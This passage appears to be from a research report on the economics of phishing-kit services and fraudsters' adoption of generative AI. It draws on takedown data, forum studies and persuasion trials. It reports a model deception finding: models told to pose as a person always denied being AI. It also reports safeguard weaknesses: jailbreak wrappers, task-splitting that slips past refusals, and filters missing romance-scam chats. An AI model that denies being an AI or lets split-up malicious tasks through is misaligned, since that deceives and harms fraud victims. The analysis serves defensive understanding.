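Tycoon 2FA also took far fewer messages per victim than the Storm botnet. Microsoft counted an average of 15.1 million Tycoon 2FA messages a month in the second half of 2025. At that rate, which is probably too high for the service's first year, Microsoft would have counted about 470 million messages before the takedown, or 8,500 for each victim among its customers. Even Storm's fake greeting cards, which did far better than its pharmacy spam, took about thirty times as many messages for each infection. Some of Storm's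 messages went to dead addresses, and Microsoft cannot count the phishing emails it missed, but these differences probably don't explain the whole gap.

Message volume is therefore a poor predictor of harm across different kinds of fraud. Judged by volume alone, a service of Tycoon 2FA's size would have seemed negligible in 2010. Changes in volume within a single service are a better guide to harm, because the lures, targets and methods stay roughly the same.

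### Which parts of cybercrime are for sale

If offenders could buy every step of a fraud as easily as a phishing page, the limits on its growth would be much weaker. In *Plug and Prey?* (2018), van Wegberg and colleagues tested how far this was possible. They divided the main criminal business models into components and looked for sellers of each component in six years of data from eight anonymous online markets, from Silk Road to AlphaBay.

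Most components were on sale somewhere, but the choice was narrow and sales were often modest. Cash-out services had the most listings and the highest revenue. Van Wegberg and colleagues estimated that all cybercrime goods and services brought in at least $15 million between 2011 and 2017, a significant part of it from retail customers, not other criminal businesses. The trade was growing, but much less evenly than earlier accounts of a fully commercialised underground had assumed.

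An average of about $2.5 million a year is small for eight markets, given that LabHost alone received $1.17 million in two and a half years. The estimate is deliberately conservative, and some of the trade has always taken place outside these markets. Tycoon 2FA, for example, was sold through Telegram and Signal. The ranking of the components is more informative than the total. Offenders spent most on help with cash-out, presumably because they found that part hardest to do themselves.

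Phishing pages, by contrast, had become very cheap compared with what they helped to steal. LabHost's fees came to about 1% of its victims' losses, so giving the service away would have added little to its customers' profits. Kits increase fraud mainly by letting in people who could not have built the pages at a reasonable cost. The same should apply to AI that builds phishing pages, but most potential newcomers could already rent a kit, and AI will save existing subscribers very little.

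### After the March 2026 takedown

On 4 March 2026, Microsoft and Europol announced that they and their partners had seized 330 web addresses at the core of Tycoon 2FA, including its control panels. Cloudflare banned thousands of related addresses and put warning pages on those that nobody could legally seize. Companies that watched the service afterwards reached quite different conclusions:

| Who measured, and what | Before | After |
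|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: Tycoon 2FA messages | 15.1 million a month in late 2025 | 1.2 million in June 2026 |
| CrowdStrike: daily Tycoon 2FA activity | normal level | 25% of normal for two days, then back to normal |
| Okta: Tycoon 2FA phishing attempts | 11,199 in July 2025, 885 in the month before the takedown | 1,470 in the rest of March, 631 in April |
| Barracuda: attacks using four leading kits | about 20 million | over 23 million |

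The security company CrowdStrike reported the quick rebound in *Tycoon2FA Phishing-as-a-Service Platform Persists Following Takedown*. Some of the service's addresses had survived, its operators were registering new ones at their usual pace, and there was no news of arrests. This description fit March, when Microsoft recorded a fall of only 15%. The takedown would have looked like a failure after three weeks, but Microsoft recorded further falls of 22% in April, 74% in May and 20% in June.

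Microsoft reports an overall fall of 92%, which is correct but overstates the operation's effect, because it compares with the second half of 2025 and Tycoon 2FA had already shrunk before the operation. Its messages fell from about 23 million in November to 9 million in January. Microsoft suggests that this was partly seasonal and partly due to its January action against RedVDS, a rental service that many Tycoon 2FA customers used to send their emails. Microsoft's monthly percentages imply a fall of about 86% from the February 2026 level.

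Okta's *Tycoon 2FA phishing actors disperse, branch into new attacks* (2026) shows an even earlier decline. Okta manages logins for other companies, and the attempts it detected fell by 92% between July 2025 and the month before the takedown, then rose for a few weeks. Okta sees a much smaller sample than Microsoft, but its figures suggest that the takedown did not cause the whole decline. The takedown probably reduced an already declining service to a marginal one. The steepest fall came two months after the takedown, so other causes may have contributed, such as customers leaving for newer methods.

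Many customers seem to have moved to rival kits. According to Barracuda, kits such as Mamba 2FA and EvilProxy took over much of Tycoon 2FA's business, and some had copied its features. SecurityWeek's *Tycoon 2FA Loses Phishing Kit Crown Amid Surge in Attacks* reports Barracuda's figures for the four leading kits, which imply that their total use rose by about 15% within weeks.

Microsoft, whose data run to the end of June, found no replacement of similar size. Attacks using phishing pages hidden behind an "are you human?" test, a method Tycoon 2FA had dominated, fell from 11.9 million in March to 2.2 million in June. If Tycoon 2FA's customers had taken the same method to another supplier, this number should have stayed high. Barracuda may have seen an early rush to rivals that later faded, or the two companies may protect different kinds of customers.

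Some offenders switched to device code phishing, in which the victim enters a code on a genuine login page and unknowingly approves the offender's access. Okta found strong similarities between recent device code campaigns and older Tycoon 2FA ones. A service called EvilTokens sold the method, and Microsoft's *The Digital Crimes Unit* lists an action against the service in September 2026. Malicious calls over Microsoft Teams, the workplace chat program, had also risen to nearly ten times their mid-2025 level by the end of June, though nobody has shown that former Tycoon 2FA customers were making them.

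World spam took about four months to recover after the McColo shutdown, but Tycoon 2FA was still at a small fraction of its former size almost as long after its own disruption. One reason may be that its operators lost Cloudflare, which they had relied on to make their pages hard to scan. Microsoft reports that their search for a substitute went slowly. CrowdStrike also expected lasting damage to the service's reputation, which matters because people are less likely to subscribe if they doubt the service will keep running.

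### How kits spread, and what holds them back

Tycoon 2FA took about two years to go from first sale to the top of its market. LabHost had 2,000 paying users after just over two years. Darcula may have been quicker, because a security researcher was tracing its messages in 2023 and its operators had collected hundreds of thousands of cards by the middle of 2024. These services all succeeded, but many others failed, so a typical service would take longer to reach wide use or never reach it. For a tool that works, two years from launch to wide use is a reasonable starting assumption.

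Microsoft attributes some of Tycoon 2FA's growth to the disruption of two competitors, Caffeine and RaccoonO365. This is more plausible for Caffeine than for RaccoonO365, because Microsoft seized 338 RaccoonO365 websites in September 2025, after Tycoon 2FA was already dominant. A takedown that doesn't reduce demand can help any rival that is ready to take on the customers, so a forecast should not assume that a service's users stop committing crimes when it shuts down.

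The people who build these services keep little of the money stolen through them. Zak Coyne, who created and ran LabHost, received $230,000. His customers' victims lost at least £100 million, or between £10,000 and £50,000 per customer, depending on which user count is right. The customers also had expenses, and a few of them probably took most of the money.

Growth also makes a service easier to catch. LabHost was available on the open web, and police eventually obtained its server data, arrested 37 people and sent 800 users personal messages describing what they had done. Tycoon 2FA's operator was more careful and refused to sell to Microsoft's investigators without an introduction from a trusted intermediary. This caution protects the seller but turns away the inexperienced customers who would otherwise make the service grow.

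Passkeys limit phishing kits more directly. A passkey is a login key, stored on the user's device, that works only at the real site's address, so a relay like Tycoon 2FA's has nothing useful to pass on. Wider use of passkeys should shrink the market for such kits, but it will do less against device code phishing, because in that case the victim logs in at the real site.

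## How fraudsters have taken up generative AI

Offenders had to find a seller before they could use a botnet or a phishing kit, but from November 2022 they could open ChatGPT in a browser like anyone else. This makes their use of generative AI hard to measure, because no criminal server holds the records. Most of the evidence comes from forums where offenders talk to each other and from AI companies that have caught offenders using their products. Offenders on the forums express a good deal of scepticism about AI, while the companies describe organised groups that use it in much of their work.

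### What forum users do with AI

Hughes and colleagues searched an archive of cybercrime forums for AI-related words and kept 97,895 threads started between November 2022 and December 2025. They read about 3,200 of these closely, and one researcher went through more than 20,000 further discussions. They later read 575 threads from a larger sample that ran to 10 July 2026.

The figure of 97,895 overstates how much AI was discussed, because the search words included "model" and "prompt" and a single match was enough to include a whole thread. When the researchers grouped the threads by subject, no AI-related subject drew more than 100 new threads in any month.

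The researchers compared what they read with two scenarios, for the most and the least that AI might plausibly change the trade. They call the first the Stand-Alone Complex, after a science-fiction series. In it, AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps with little supervision) take over much of the work that crime services now divide among many people, and one person can buy a "crime-gang-in-a-box" and live off the income. They call the second Vibercrime, after "vibe coding", which means having software written by describing what it should do in ordinary language. In this scenario, skilled offenders work somewhat faster, novices produce a glut of fragile tools, and the trade keeps its present structure.

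Up to the end of 2025, the forums showed only traces of either. People used AI mostly in schemes that were already heavily automated and earned very little per attempt, such as websites stuffed with text to collect advertising money, bot accounts on social media, and some romance scams. Several of the methods they shared promised only a few hundred dollars a week and still required hours of copying, pasting and editing.

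Saturation was already a problem in these schemes, and AI often made it worse. Google's new AI summaries took visitors away from spam websites, and the owners responded by using AI to produce more sites. Romance scammers complained that some of their usual targets now talked to chatbots instead and that others had become suspicious of anything that seemed automated. A few scammers switched to having fewer, more personal conversations and charging more for them. One user described using a single invented face and a cloned voice, with live deepfake video only in very specific cases.

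AI gave novices little help. People who could already program saved time on routine tasks, but novices could not tell which part of the code had failed. They also found it easier to use the ready-made scripts that circulate on the forums. Services like LabHost had largely removed the need for programming skill before AI arrived.

In January 2026, coding assistants, especially Anthropic's Claude, began to spread widely on the forums, around the time they became popular at ordinary software companies. Offenders used them mainly for the general programming that any online business needs. Beginners still complained that they could not get anything useful out of them. Users often announced that they had finished a project with AI, then complained that they could not make money from it. Freelance programmers reported falling prices.

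Hughes and colleagues have also become less dismissive. In an earlier version of their paper, they suggested that even talk of Vibercrime might overstate the disruption so far. In the updated version they still find no rupture, but they describe disruptive uptake in "logistics and automation", especially in bot farming, approach emails and frauds that rely on conversation. "Logistics" overstates this uptake, because in the data up to December 2025 they found almost no discussion of AI agents that run servers, manage botnets or handle cash-out, the dull jobs that limited earlier crime services.

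### Mentions of AI along the chain

Sundriyal and colleagues searched for 32 AI-related expressions in 373,024 posts and comments from the same Dread communities they had used to study the division of labour.

| Stage | Posts and comments with an AI term | Share of the stage's content | First mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 682 | 1.04% | before ChatGPT |
| Stolen data | 96 | 0.09% | before ChatGPT |
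| Fraud techniques | 286 | 0.17% | before ChatGPT |
| Forged identities | 30 | 0.18% | before ChatGPT |
| Execution (discussion of banks) | 3 | 0.05% | 18 months after |
| Extraction (laundering) | 5 | 0.04% | 27 months after |
| All | 1,102 | 0.30% | |

They conclude from this that AI enters the fraud economy through the hacking community and reaches the last two stages only after a long delay. The low counts in those stages are probably not just chance. If AI came up there as often as in the other non-hacking communities, the expected counts would be about 9 mentions in the banking community and 15 in the laundering community.

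The delays are much less certain, because they rest on three and five mentions. If three mentions fell at random over the 38 months after ChatGPT's release, the chance that none came in the first 18 months would be about one in seven. For five mentions, the chance that none came in the first 27 months would be about one in 500, but only if the mentions were independent. Several may have come from a single conversation, and if there were only two conversations, the chance would rise to about one in twelve.

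Sundriyal and colleagues also report that mentions of AI rose twentyfold after ChatGPT's release, from 1.4 to 29.1 a month. They divided the later mentions by 35 months, but their stated collection period, which ends in January 2026, includes 38 months after the release. Dividing by 38 lowers the increase only slightly, to about nineteenfold.

A more serious problem is that their search terms are mostly product names and technical expressions, and don't include the word "AI" on its own. The search would therefore miss someone who wrote "just get AI to do it". A launderer who has a chatbot translate a message also has little reason to mention it. The researchers say they cannot tell whether AI's role in the later stages is really limited, is arriving late, or simply doesn't come up in semi-public discussion.

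### Why dark AI failed where phishing kits succeeded

The closest equivalent to a phishing kit would be a chatbot made for crime. From early 2023, sellers advertised dark AI, chatbots sold to offenders as having no safety limits, under names such as WormGPT and FraudGPT. Security companies and journalists gave these products a lot of attention. Hughes and colleagues found many requests for free access and long speculative threads on the forums, but no significant evidence that anyone had used the tools successfully.

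Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* reports that many criminal AI products were wrappers. They passed the customer's question to a mainstream model together with a jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules. One much-reported product soon left the market, and people who said they had developed it conceded that anyone could get the same or better results from a jailbroken ChatGPT. Hughes and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Lin and colleagues, which found that 212 criminal AI services ran on only eight underlying systems.

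New launches soon became rarer, at least on the forums the security company Sophos follows. In November 2023, Sophos reported on ten such chatbots. A year later, its *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train (yet)* listed only three new ones. One had a broken download link, one seemed to be unfinished, and a forum user dismissed the third as no different from normal ChatGPT.

In *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) analysed 163 threads posted on 21 forums between January and July 2025. They counted 27 criminal AI products, 21 of which came up only once or twice. Of the 61 threads about legal AI tools, 32 mentioned ChatGPT, 17 DeepSeek and 12 Claude.

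Dark AI failed partly because a subscription mostly supplied a paragraph of text that others posted for free, sometimes along with a weaker model. A phishing subscription, by contrast, does continuing work that customers cannot easily do themselves, such as running a relay and replacing blocked web addresses. Users also worried that dark AI sellers might be police or might steal their data, but distrust alone does not explain the failure, because early phishing kits did steal from their users and spread anyway.

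Building a better model would have been expensive. The security company ReliaQuest points out that criminals face the same computing bills and unreliable output as everyone else, so the underground market has concentrated on selling access to existing models. For example, Dupont and colleagues found someone reselling accounts with a $250-a-month Google AI subscription for $80 each.

One wrapper does seem to have found customers. Anthropic (2025) lists, among other AI-enhanced frauds, a romance-scam bot that ran on several AI models. The bot worked inside the messaging app Telegram and had more than 10,000 monthly users, according to the press report *‘Vibe-hacking’ is now a top AI threat*. That is about five times as many as Tycoon 2FA had, although it is unclear how many of the bot's users paid or ever defrauded anyone. The bot advertised Claude as a "high EQ model" and helped people write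 warm, persuasive messages in languages they did not speak well. It may have done better than chatbots that promised to do anything because it offered help with a particular task.

### AI as a feature of other crime services

Sellers have also added AI to tools that offenders already understood. By about the end of 2024, Sophos had seen it in a handful of programs for spamming, mass mailing and sorting through stolen data. One mailing program could use an OpenAI model to write emails as it sent them. This feature is a natural successor to Cutwail's templates, and it supplies the phishing emails, which Tycoon 2FA left to its customers.

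In the threads that Dupont and colleagues read, sellers offered software that phones victims, talks to them in several languages, and asks for a one-time code or transfers them to a human. Others offered to build such systems to order. One forum user warned that the seller of an expensive calling tool could also have every stolen login sent to himself.

Hughes and colleagues, by contrast, found no serious tools for sale that used a language model, most likely because the forums they studied are open to anyone. Dupont and colleagues included some forums that admit members only by invitation or after vetting. However, an advert does not show that a product works or sells, and none of these studies has sales records like those from Cutwail or LabHost.

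### What model safeguards achieve

AI companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, and they monitor accounts and ban some of them. Hughes and colleagues, who are generally critical of the AI industry, concluded that these safeguards were working better than one might expect, though people keep finding jailbreaks. In 2023, forum users shared jailbreaks with some success. From late 2024, they complained that working ones were hard to find and usually lasted a few days or a week. By 2026, the methods had become elaborate.

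A jailbreak that fails after a week may satisfy a curious user, but it is too unreliable for a business that has to send messages every day. Many users turned to models they could download and run themselves, where a jailbreak keeps working because nobody updates the model. These models were slower and less capable, and needed expensive hardware. Monitoring also deters some people. Users in both forum studies knew a chatbot company could see what they typed, and some warned others to leave out anything that might identify them.

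The evidence that safeguards work comes largely from complaints about them, and people who have found a reliable way around them have good reason to keep quiet. Nobody has measured how much fraud the safeguards prevent. They are weakest when harmful work is split into small tasks that look innocent. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an Iranian user building phishing pages and spying software. Claude refused nine out of ten of the user's openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the user split the work into small web-development tasks.

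Fraud can be split into innocent-looking tasks more easily than most crimes. A request to translate a friendly message or draft a job advert looks the same whoever makes it, so an AI company can recognise the fraud only by looking at all of the account's activity. Downloadable models are also more likely to be good enough for friendly messages than for difficult programming. Safeguards therefore probably slow down malware development more than romance scams.

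### What organised groups do with AI

AI companies can see users who never post on a forum. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) reports that a network in Cambodia used ChatGPT to translate and write comments on X, Facebook, Instagram and LINE. The network ran romance-baiting scams, in which weeks of friendly or romantic messages lead to a fake investment. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025), published later that year, reports that the company had disrupted networks probably based in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria within three months.

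Another network posed as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia. Its staff typed some prompts by hand and also used an automated chatbot. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes this combination as unusual, which suggests that most of the scam networks OpenAI had caught by then were not leaving conversations to a chatbot.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) gives the best description of daily work in a scam network. The network was probably in or near Poipet, a Cambodian border city known for scam compounds, and ran investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation scams at the same time. Some staff used ChatGPT to deceive victims, while others used it to draft internal announcements, translate messages between colleagues, and keep records of workers' debts, fines and salary deductions. Some of the workers may have been trafficked.

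Forum users seemed to have no AI tools for this boring administrative work, but the network needed only an ordinary chatbot to do it. The network also used ChatGPT to make adverts for "chatter" jobs that included flights and meals, so AI had not replaced the people who type to victims. OpenAI estimates that the network may have dealt with hundreds of targets, but could not establish the losses.

Anthropic makes a much stronger claim about hacking, which supplies fraudsters with data. It says AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-backed teams and individuals. In one case, AI agents did nearly all the work of stealing login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Another attacker used Claude, partly through an access key stolen from a victim, to develop a shop for stolen card details.

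Hughes and colleagues, however, see no evidence of major structural disruption to hacking up to mid-2026. Both assessments can be right if a few capable people gain a lot and most gain little. Anthropic selected its cases because they were notable and novel, and says they are not typical.

The companies' evidence has other gaps. They do not see people who run models on their own computers, and OpenAI notes that offenders may use different companies' models at different points in one operation. The companies also have an interest in appearing vigilant. OpenAI says people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to run them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. The comparison is reassuring only if the two uses matter equally, but one scammer can use a single translated script on hundreds of people.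 Citing earlier research, Hughes and colleagues note that police have also reported AI in fraud and social engineering, but such reports do not show how common it is.

### Why forums may miss the heaviest users

Sophos researchers found mostly doubt and experimentation on the forums, but reported that Chinese-language romance-baiting groups often used AI, especially for text and images. These groups hire and train their own staff, so they have little need to ask for help on forums.

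Successful offenders also have reasons not to share what they know, because advice that works attracts competitors and police. Dupont and colleagues warn that forum conversations may contain common knowledge but leave out the valuable part, and that some participants are security analysts pretending to be criminals.

Hughes and colleagues reasonably reply that when earlier tools were useful, people on the forums soon sold guides, adaptations and technical help, even if the best operators stayed silent. If AI were transforming botnets or cash-out, some of that trade should be visible by now.

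This argument works well for hard-to-use malware like Zeus, but less well for a chatbot that anyone can use without help. Hughes and colleagues report that when forum users asked for certain AI bots, others told them to use the mainstream product. The lack of a market in tools is therefore decent evidence that AI has not changed specialised technical work, but weak evidence about its effect on translation, writing and office tasks.

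People may also post less about a tool once it works well. Threads about using AI to write articles peaked soon after ChatGPT's release and then declined, which Hughes and colleagues interpret as a sign that the methods had matured. A drop in posts can therefore mean either that people have given up on a tool or that they now take it for granted.

### How fast AI spread compared with earlier tools

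Dupont and colleagues describe criminal use of AI in the first half of 2025 as "experimental curiosity", with a small core of innovators and no critical mass. Yet about half of the spam in Barracuda's sample was AI-generated in April 2025. AI had evidently become routine for one simple task while forum users were still arguing about whether it was useful, so a single adoption curve for "AI in cybercrime" would be misleading.

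| Tool | Available from | In wide use by | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutwail botnet | 2007 | May 2009 | about 2 years |
| Tycoon 2FA | August 2023 | mid-2025 | about 2 years |
| AI-written spam | November 2022 | April 2025 | at most 2 years 5 months |
| AI coding assistants on forums | November 2022 | early 2026 | about 3 years |
| Dark AI | early 2023 | not by mid-2026 | |

Fraudsters took a similar time to adopt AI as they did the older tools, but the figure depends on the starting date. The ChatGPT of 2022 was a much weaker programmer than the Claude models of 2026. Forum users took up coding assistants at almost the same time as the software industry, so there was hardly any delay once the models were good enough. For general-purpose AI, uptake in ordinary business may predict timing better than the two years that a successful phishing service needed.

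AI has also spread among fraudsters without a central criminal supplier. The Tycoon 2FA takedown disrupted about 2,000 customers at once, but no single takedown can do the same to offenders who use ordinary chatbots. AI companies can still ban accounts one network at a time and make their models harder to misuse.

This evidence describes what offenders had done by the middle of 2026, mostly with models already behind the best available. Anthropic found Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models in its misuse cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Its more capable Fable and Mythos models appeared in only one case, in which someone was illicitly using a model's output to train another model. Stronger safeguards may explain this, or offenders may not have needed anything better. Either way, the evidence cannot show how much fraud the newer models would make possible. Hughes and colleagues expect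 new criminal markets to appear if ordinary businesses learn to automate whole jobs with AI agents, which most had not managed when they wrote.

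## What AI changes in dealing with each victim

A botnet could send a message to a million people, and a phishing kit could collect passwords from those who believed it, but neither could answer someone who wrote back. That hardly matters if the victim only has to fill in a form, but it matters a great deal if they have doubts, ask for a photograph or go quiet for three days. Until recently, a person had to handle these situations, and the cost of that person's time limited how many victims an offender could pursue.

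### The people who do the talking

Romance-baiting scams take weeks of conversation with each victim, and the gangs that run them use forced labour for much of this work. At least 300,000 people work in scam operations across Southeast Asia, according to UN News (2026). *UN says online scam center trafficking is skyrocketing* (Shelton, 2026) reports that the UN's migration agency gives the same number for people exploited by gangs. The two figures may come from the same source, and neither separates captives from willing staff. UN Geneva's *UN report exposes torture, rape in Southeast Asia’s multi-billion-dollar scam centres* (2026) describes guarded compounds where trafficked workers face torture and sexual abuse.

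*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) draws on interviews with 145 scam insiders about their work. Most were low-level scammers who had survived trafficking, and 30 had other roles, such as manager, money launderer or AI specialist. In one Myanmar division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff worked only on finding targets and winning their trust. They opened social media accounts with bought identities, which often cost $70 to $100 each, and wrote to strangers, for example by pretending to have the wrong number. They then had to find out the target's age, job, family background and investment experience, and their team used the answers to decide whether to continue. Senior staff took over when it was time to ask for money.

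The 87% comes from a single division, so other compounds may differ. But insiders consistently described this split between junior and senior work. The junior work needed little talent. Workers had only weeks of training and copied much of what they sent from scripts. Managers set quotas, threatened those who missed them, and kept workers in debt with inflated charges, including one for "breathing seaside air".

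UN News also cites an estimate that the industry takes in about $64 billion a year worldwide. Dividing that by 300,000 workers gives $213,000 each, which overstates revenue per worker because the revenue is global but the worker count covers only Southeast Asia. Even a quarter of that amount would probably be far more than a gang spends on housing and guarding a captive, so cheaper labour would add only modestly to an existing compound's profits. AI would matter more to the gangs if it let them hold more conversations or persuade more victims.

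From late 2024, Gressel and colleagues asked 34 insiders about AI, and all said they used ChatGPT every day. Workers pasted in a victim's messages and had it draft a reply, translate, or make their own draft sound like an "upper-class professional". Fewer than 35% described more ambitious trials, such as one worker using AI to answer several victims at once. Nobody reported that AI ran the trust-building stage alone. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than access to the models. The interviews ended in 2025, so the relative costs may already have changed.

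### Which replies are worth pursuing

Every reply presents an offender with a small investment decision, which Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, put into a simple model. Pursuing someone costs an amount *C*, mostly in time. If the person would eventually pay, the offender makes a net gain *G*, and otherwise loses *C*. When the chance of success is *p*, the expected return is

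*pG − (1 − p)C*,

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *C / (G + C)*.

Suppose a victim pays $2,000 and the conversation costs $20 in labour. Pursuing someone is then profitable on average only if their chance of paying is above 1% ($20/$2,000). If software can hold the same conversation for $0.50, the threshold drops to 0.025%, or one in 4,000.

The model suggests an answer to the question in Herley's title, why Nigerian scammers say they are from Nigeria. Advance-fee emails promise a fortune in return for a small payment. In one online collection of them, 51% mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned a different West African country. Most people recognise this story as a scam. In the model, that helps the scammer, because sending the email takes almost no effort while answering replies takes a lot. A ridiculous story discourages people who would chat for a week and then back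 out, so those who still reply are unusually likely to pay. Herley argues that a more believable email would bring in more replies, including more from potential victims, but less profit.

### What cheap conversation predicts

If conversation becomes forty times cheaper, the number of victims rises less than fortyfold, because offenders were already pursuing the best prospects. Herley's method gives a rough idea of the increase. The table below applies it to a million people who have replied, each of whom would bring in $2,000 or nothing. The offender can rank them by how promising they look, but given one person who would pay and one who wouldn't, ranks the one who would pay higher only 90% of the time.

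| Repliers who would eventually pay | Conversations pursued at $20 each | Victims | Conversations pursued at $0.50 each | Victims | Increase in victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 189,000 | 8,180 | 873,000 | 9,980 | 1.2-fold |
| 1 in 1,000 | 14,900 | 356 | 444,000 | 953 | 2.7-fold |
| 1 in 10,000 | 280 | 5 | 79,000 | 66 | 13-fold |

These numbers depend on the assumptions, including that software persuades people as well as a human does and that nothing else limits the offender. The pattern is more reliable. Automating the conversation adds few victims to a scam that already works on many people, but many to one that works on hardly anyone. It also increases the number of conversations far more than the number of victims. In the middle row, thirty times as many people have a scammer writing to them, but less than three times as many lose money.

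Herley showed that people are safer when offenders have to divide them into many small groups, each needing its own approach, because each group has too few victims to justify the search. Small language communities have this protection, for example, but cheap conversation removes much of it. It also makes smaller thefts profitable. If 1% of conversations succeed, each successful theft has to bring in more than $2,000 when a conversation costs $20, but only more than $50 when it costs $0.50.

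A lower cost per attempt also helps newcomers. Herley describes an offender who has $10,000, spends $20 per attempt and succeeds once in a thousand attempts on average. The money pays for 500 attempts, so the offender has about a 60% chance of running out before the first victim pays. At $0.50 per attempt, the money would pay for 20,000 attempts, and the offender would be very unlikely to run out before the first success.

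Opening messages should become more plausible, since AI lets offenders answer more people who will never pay. Offenders would still need to filter these people out, but could do so later, before the conversation reaches senior staff or uses up a bank account. Scam compounds already work this way, starting with an innocent-looking "wrong number" text and asking about money later. Coerced labour made this affordable before AI did, so a rise in believable openings would not by itself show that AI was responsible.

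AI would make it somewhat less effective to waste scammers' time with fake replies. Some people do this deliberately, and Herley recommended doing more of it because it makes real victims harder to find. But a wasted conversation would cost the scammer $0.50 instead of $20, so defenders would probably have to automate their replies too.

### Trials of AI-written phishing

Most experiments on AI and persuasion have measured whether people click a link in an email, which is simpler than a conversation. They usually concern spear phishing, in which the sender tailors the message to the recipient.

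For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent emails to 101 people recruited around universities, who thought they had signed up for targeted marketing. An AI tool looked each person up online and wrote to them about their work. Of the people who received AI-written emails, 54% clicked the link, compared with 54% for emails written by human experts, 56% for AI-written emails that a person had checked, and 12% for an ordinary phishing email. A journal published the study in June 2026 as *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, with the same results from 2024 models.

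Each group had only about 25 people, and the comparisons were uneven. The experts wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI wrote a separate one for each person. The ordinary phishing email was spam that the researchers had toned down until email programs accepted it. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that personal details help, but it can't show that AI writes as well as an expert who has the same information.

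*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* compared AI-personalised phishing emails with a human specialist's, using some 7,700 staff at a German university. The specialist had the same kind of public information as the AI and seven minutes per recipient. The specialist's emails got clicks from 24.2% of recipients, the AI's personalised emails from about 10%, and generic emails from about 4%, whether a person or a model had written them. Unlike Heiding and colleagues, the researchers used fairly small models that ran on their own hardware, so better models might have narrowed the gap between the AI and the specialist.

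Personalisation probably raises clicks by less than the near-tripling the study reports. The AI could write personal emails only to people with information about them online, whereas most generic emails went to people without any. A few hundred people with public information also received generic emails, and about 6% of them clicked. The click rate for personalised emails was higher than that, but less than twice as high. Personalisation made almost no difference for the people with the most information online, apparently because the models turned long profiles into vague emails.

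The AI emails were still much cheaper per click. They cost about three cents each, or 30 cents per click. The specialist's emails took almost half an hour of work per click, which would cost about $10 at $20 an hour. An offender who only wants clicks would choose the AI, even though its emails were less than half as persuasive.

The same study reviews earlier field trials, which sent everyone the same AI-written text. One by Weinz and colleagues covered 36,699 people and found click rates above 30%, particularly in smaller companies. Generic emails at the German university had a click rate of 4%, so the organisation and the choice of story seem to matter at least as much as whether AI wrote the text.

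Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, had 180 US workers rate AI-written phishing emails with four levels of personal detail, from the name of the workplace up to a colleague and a shared project. The odds that people said they would click rose 28% with each level, roughly doubling from the lowest to the highest. People found emails more convincing when the details fitted their routine, and became suspicious when details were wrong or vague. However, the participants knew the emails were fake and had supplied the details themselves, whereas a real offender would have to find those details and would sometimes get them wrong.

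Older people lose a lot of money to fraud, but there is less evidence about how they respond to AI-written messages. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 emails to 108 volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. Twelve people (11%) clicked. The researchers call them "compromised", though they had only opened a web page. The trial had no human-written emails for comparison, so it shows that AI-written phishing can work on older adults, but not whether it works better than human-written phishing.

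### A week of conversation with an AI

The trial in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* comes much closer to what a scam worker does. Gressel and colleagues asked volunteers to chat on WhatsApp with two partners for seven days, at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a person with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other was an AI system built from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which made small typing errors, waited before replying and went offline at night. The volunteers did not know that one partner was an AI. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app.

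Of the 22 people who finished, 46% did what the AI asked and 18% did what the human asked. They also reported trusting the AI more than the human, and sent it most of their messages. One said the AI made them feel "heard and understood". Some became suspicious at times but accepted simple excuses, even when the AI forgot a name or introduced itself twice.

The difference in compliance is about ten people against four. Chance alone would produce a gap that large 3% to 18% of the time, depending on how many people installed both apps. The requests also differed, since the human recommended a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app. The human partners were university staff doing this as part of their job, and Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers have more practice and more desperate motives. The result on trust is statistically stronger. An AI from early 2025 could probably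 keep up a friendly conversation for a week about as well as a lightly trained person, and perhaps better.

AI companies' safeguards did little to prevent this. Gressel and colleagues told three leading models to pose as a person and asked them, in five different ways and 20 times each, whether they were an AI. The models denied it every time. The messages in the early weeks of a romance-baiting scam are friendly, and three widely used content filters flagged none of 250 simulated romance-baiting conversations as scams, although one of the filters caught nearly all the simulated tax scams.

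All these trials used text. Dupont and colleagues found forum sellers advertising software that phones victims, but it is hard to infer from typed conversations how persuasive it would be, since a live call leaves no time to hide a slow or odd answer. Automation might save more labor on calls than on messages, however, because a scam worker can manage dozens of chats at once but only one phone call.

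### From clicks and trust to money

The experiments measured clicks and trust built over a week, both of which come well before a payment. They also differ from real fraud in ways that raise some results and lower others. Participants in the 2024 phishing trial expected emails connected with a study, which probably made them more likely to click. The German university had warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably made them more careful. The volunteers in the WhatsApp trial had agreed to talk to their partners every day, whereas many real targets ignore the first message. The researchers had also told the volunteers that both partners were people.

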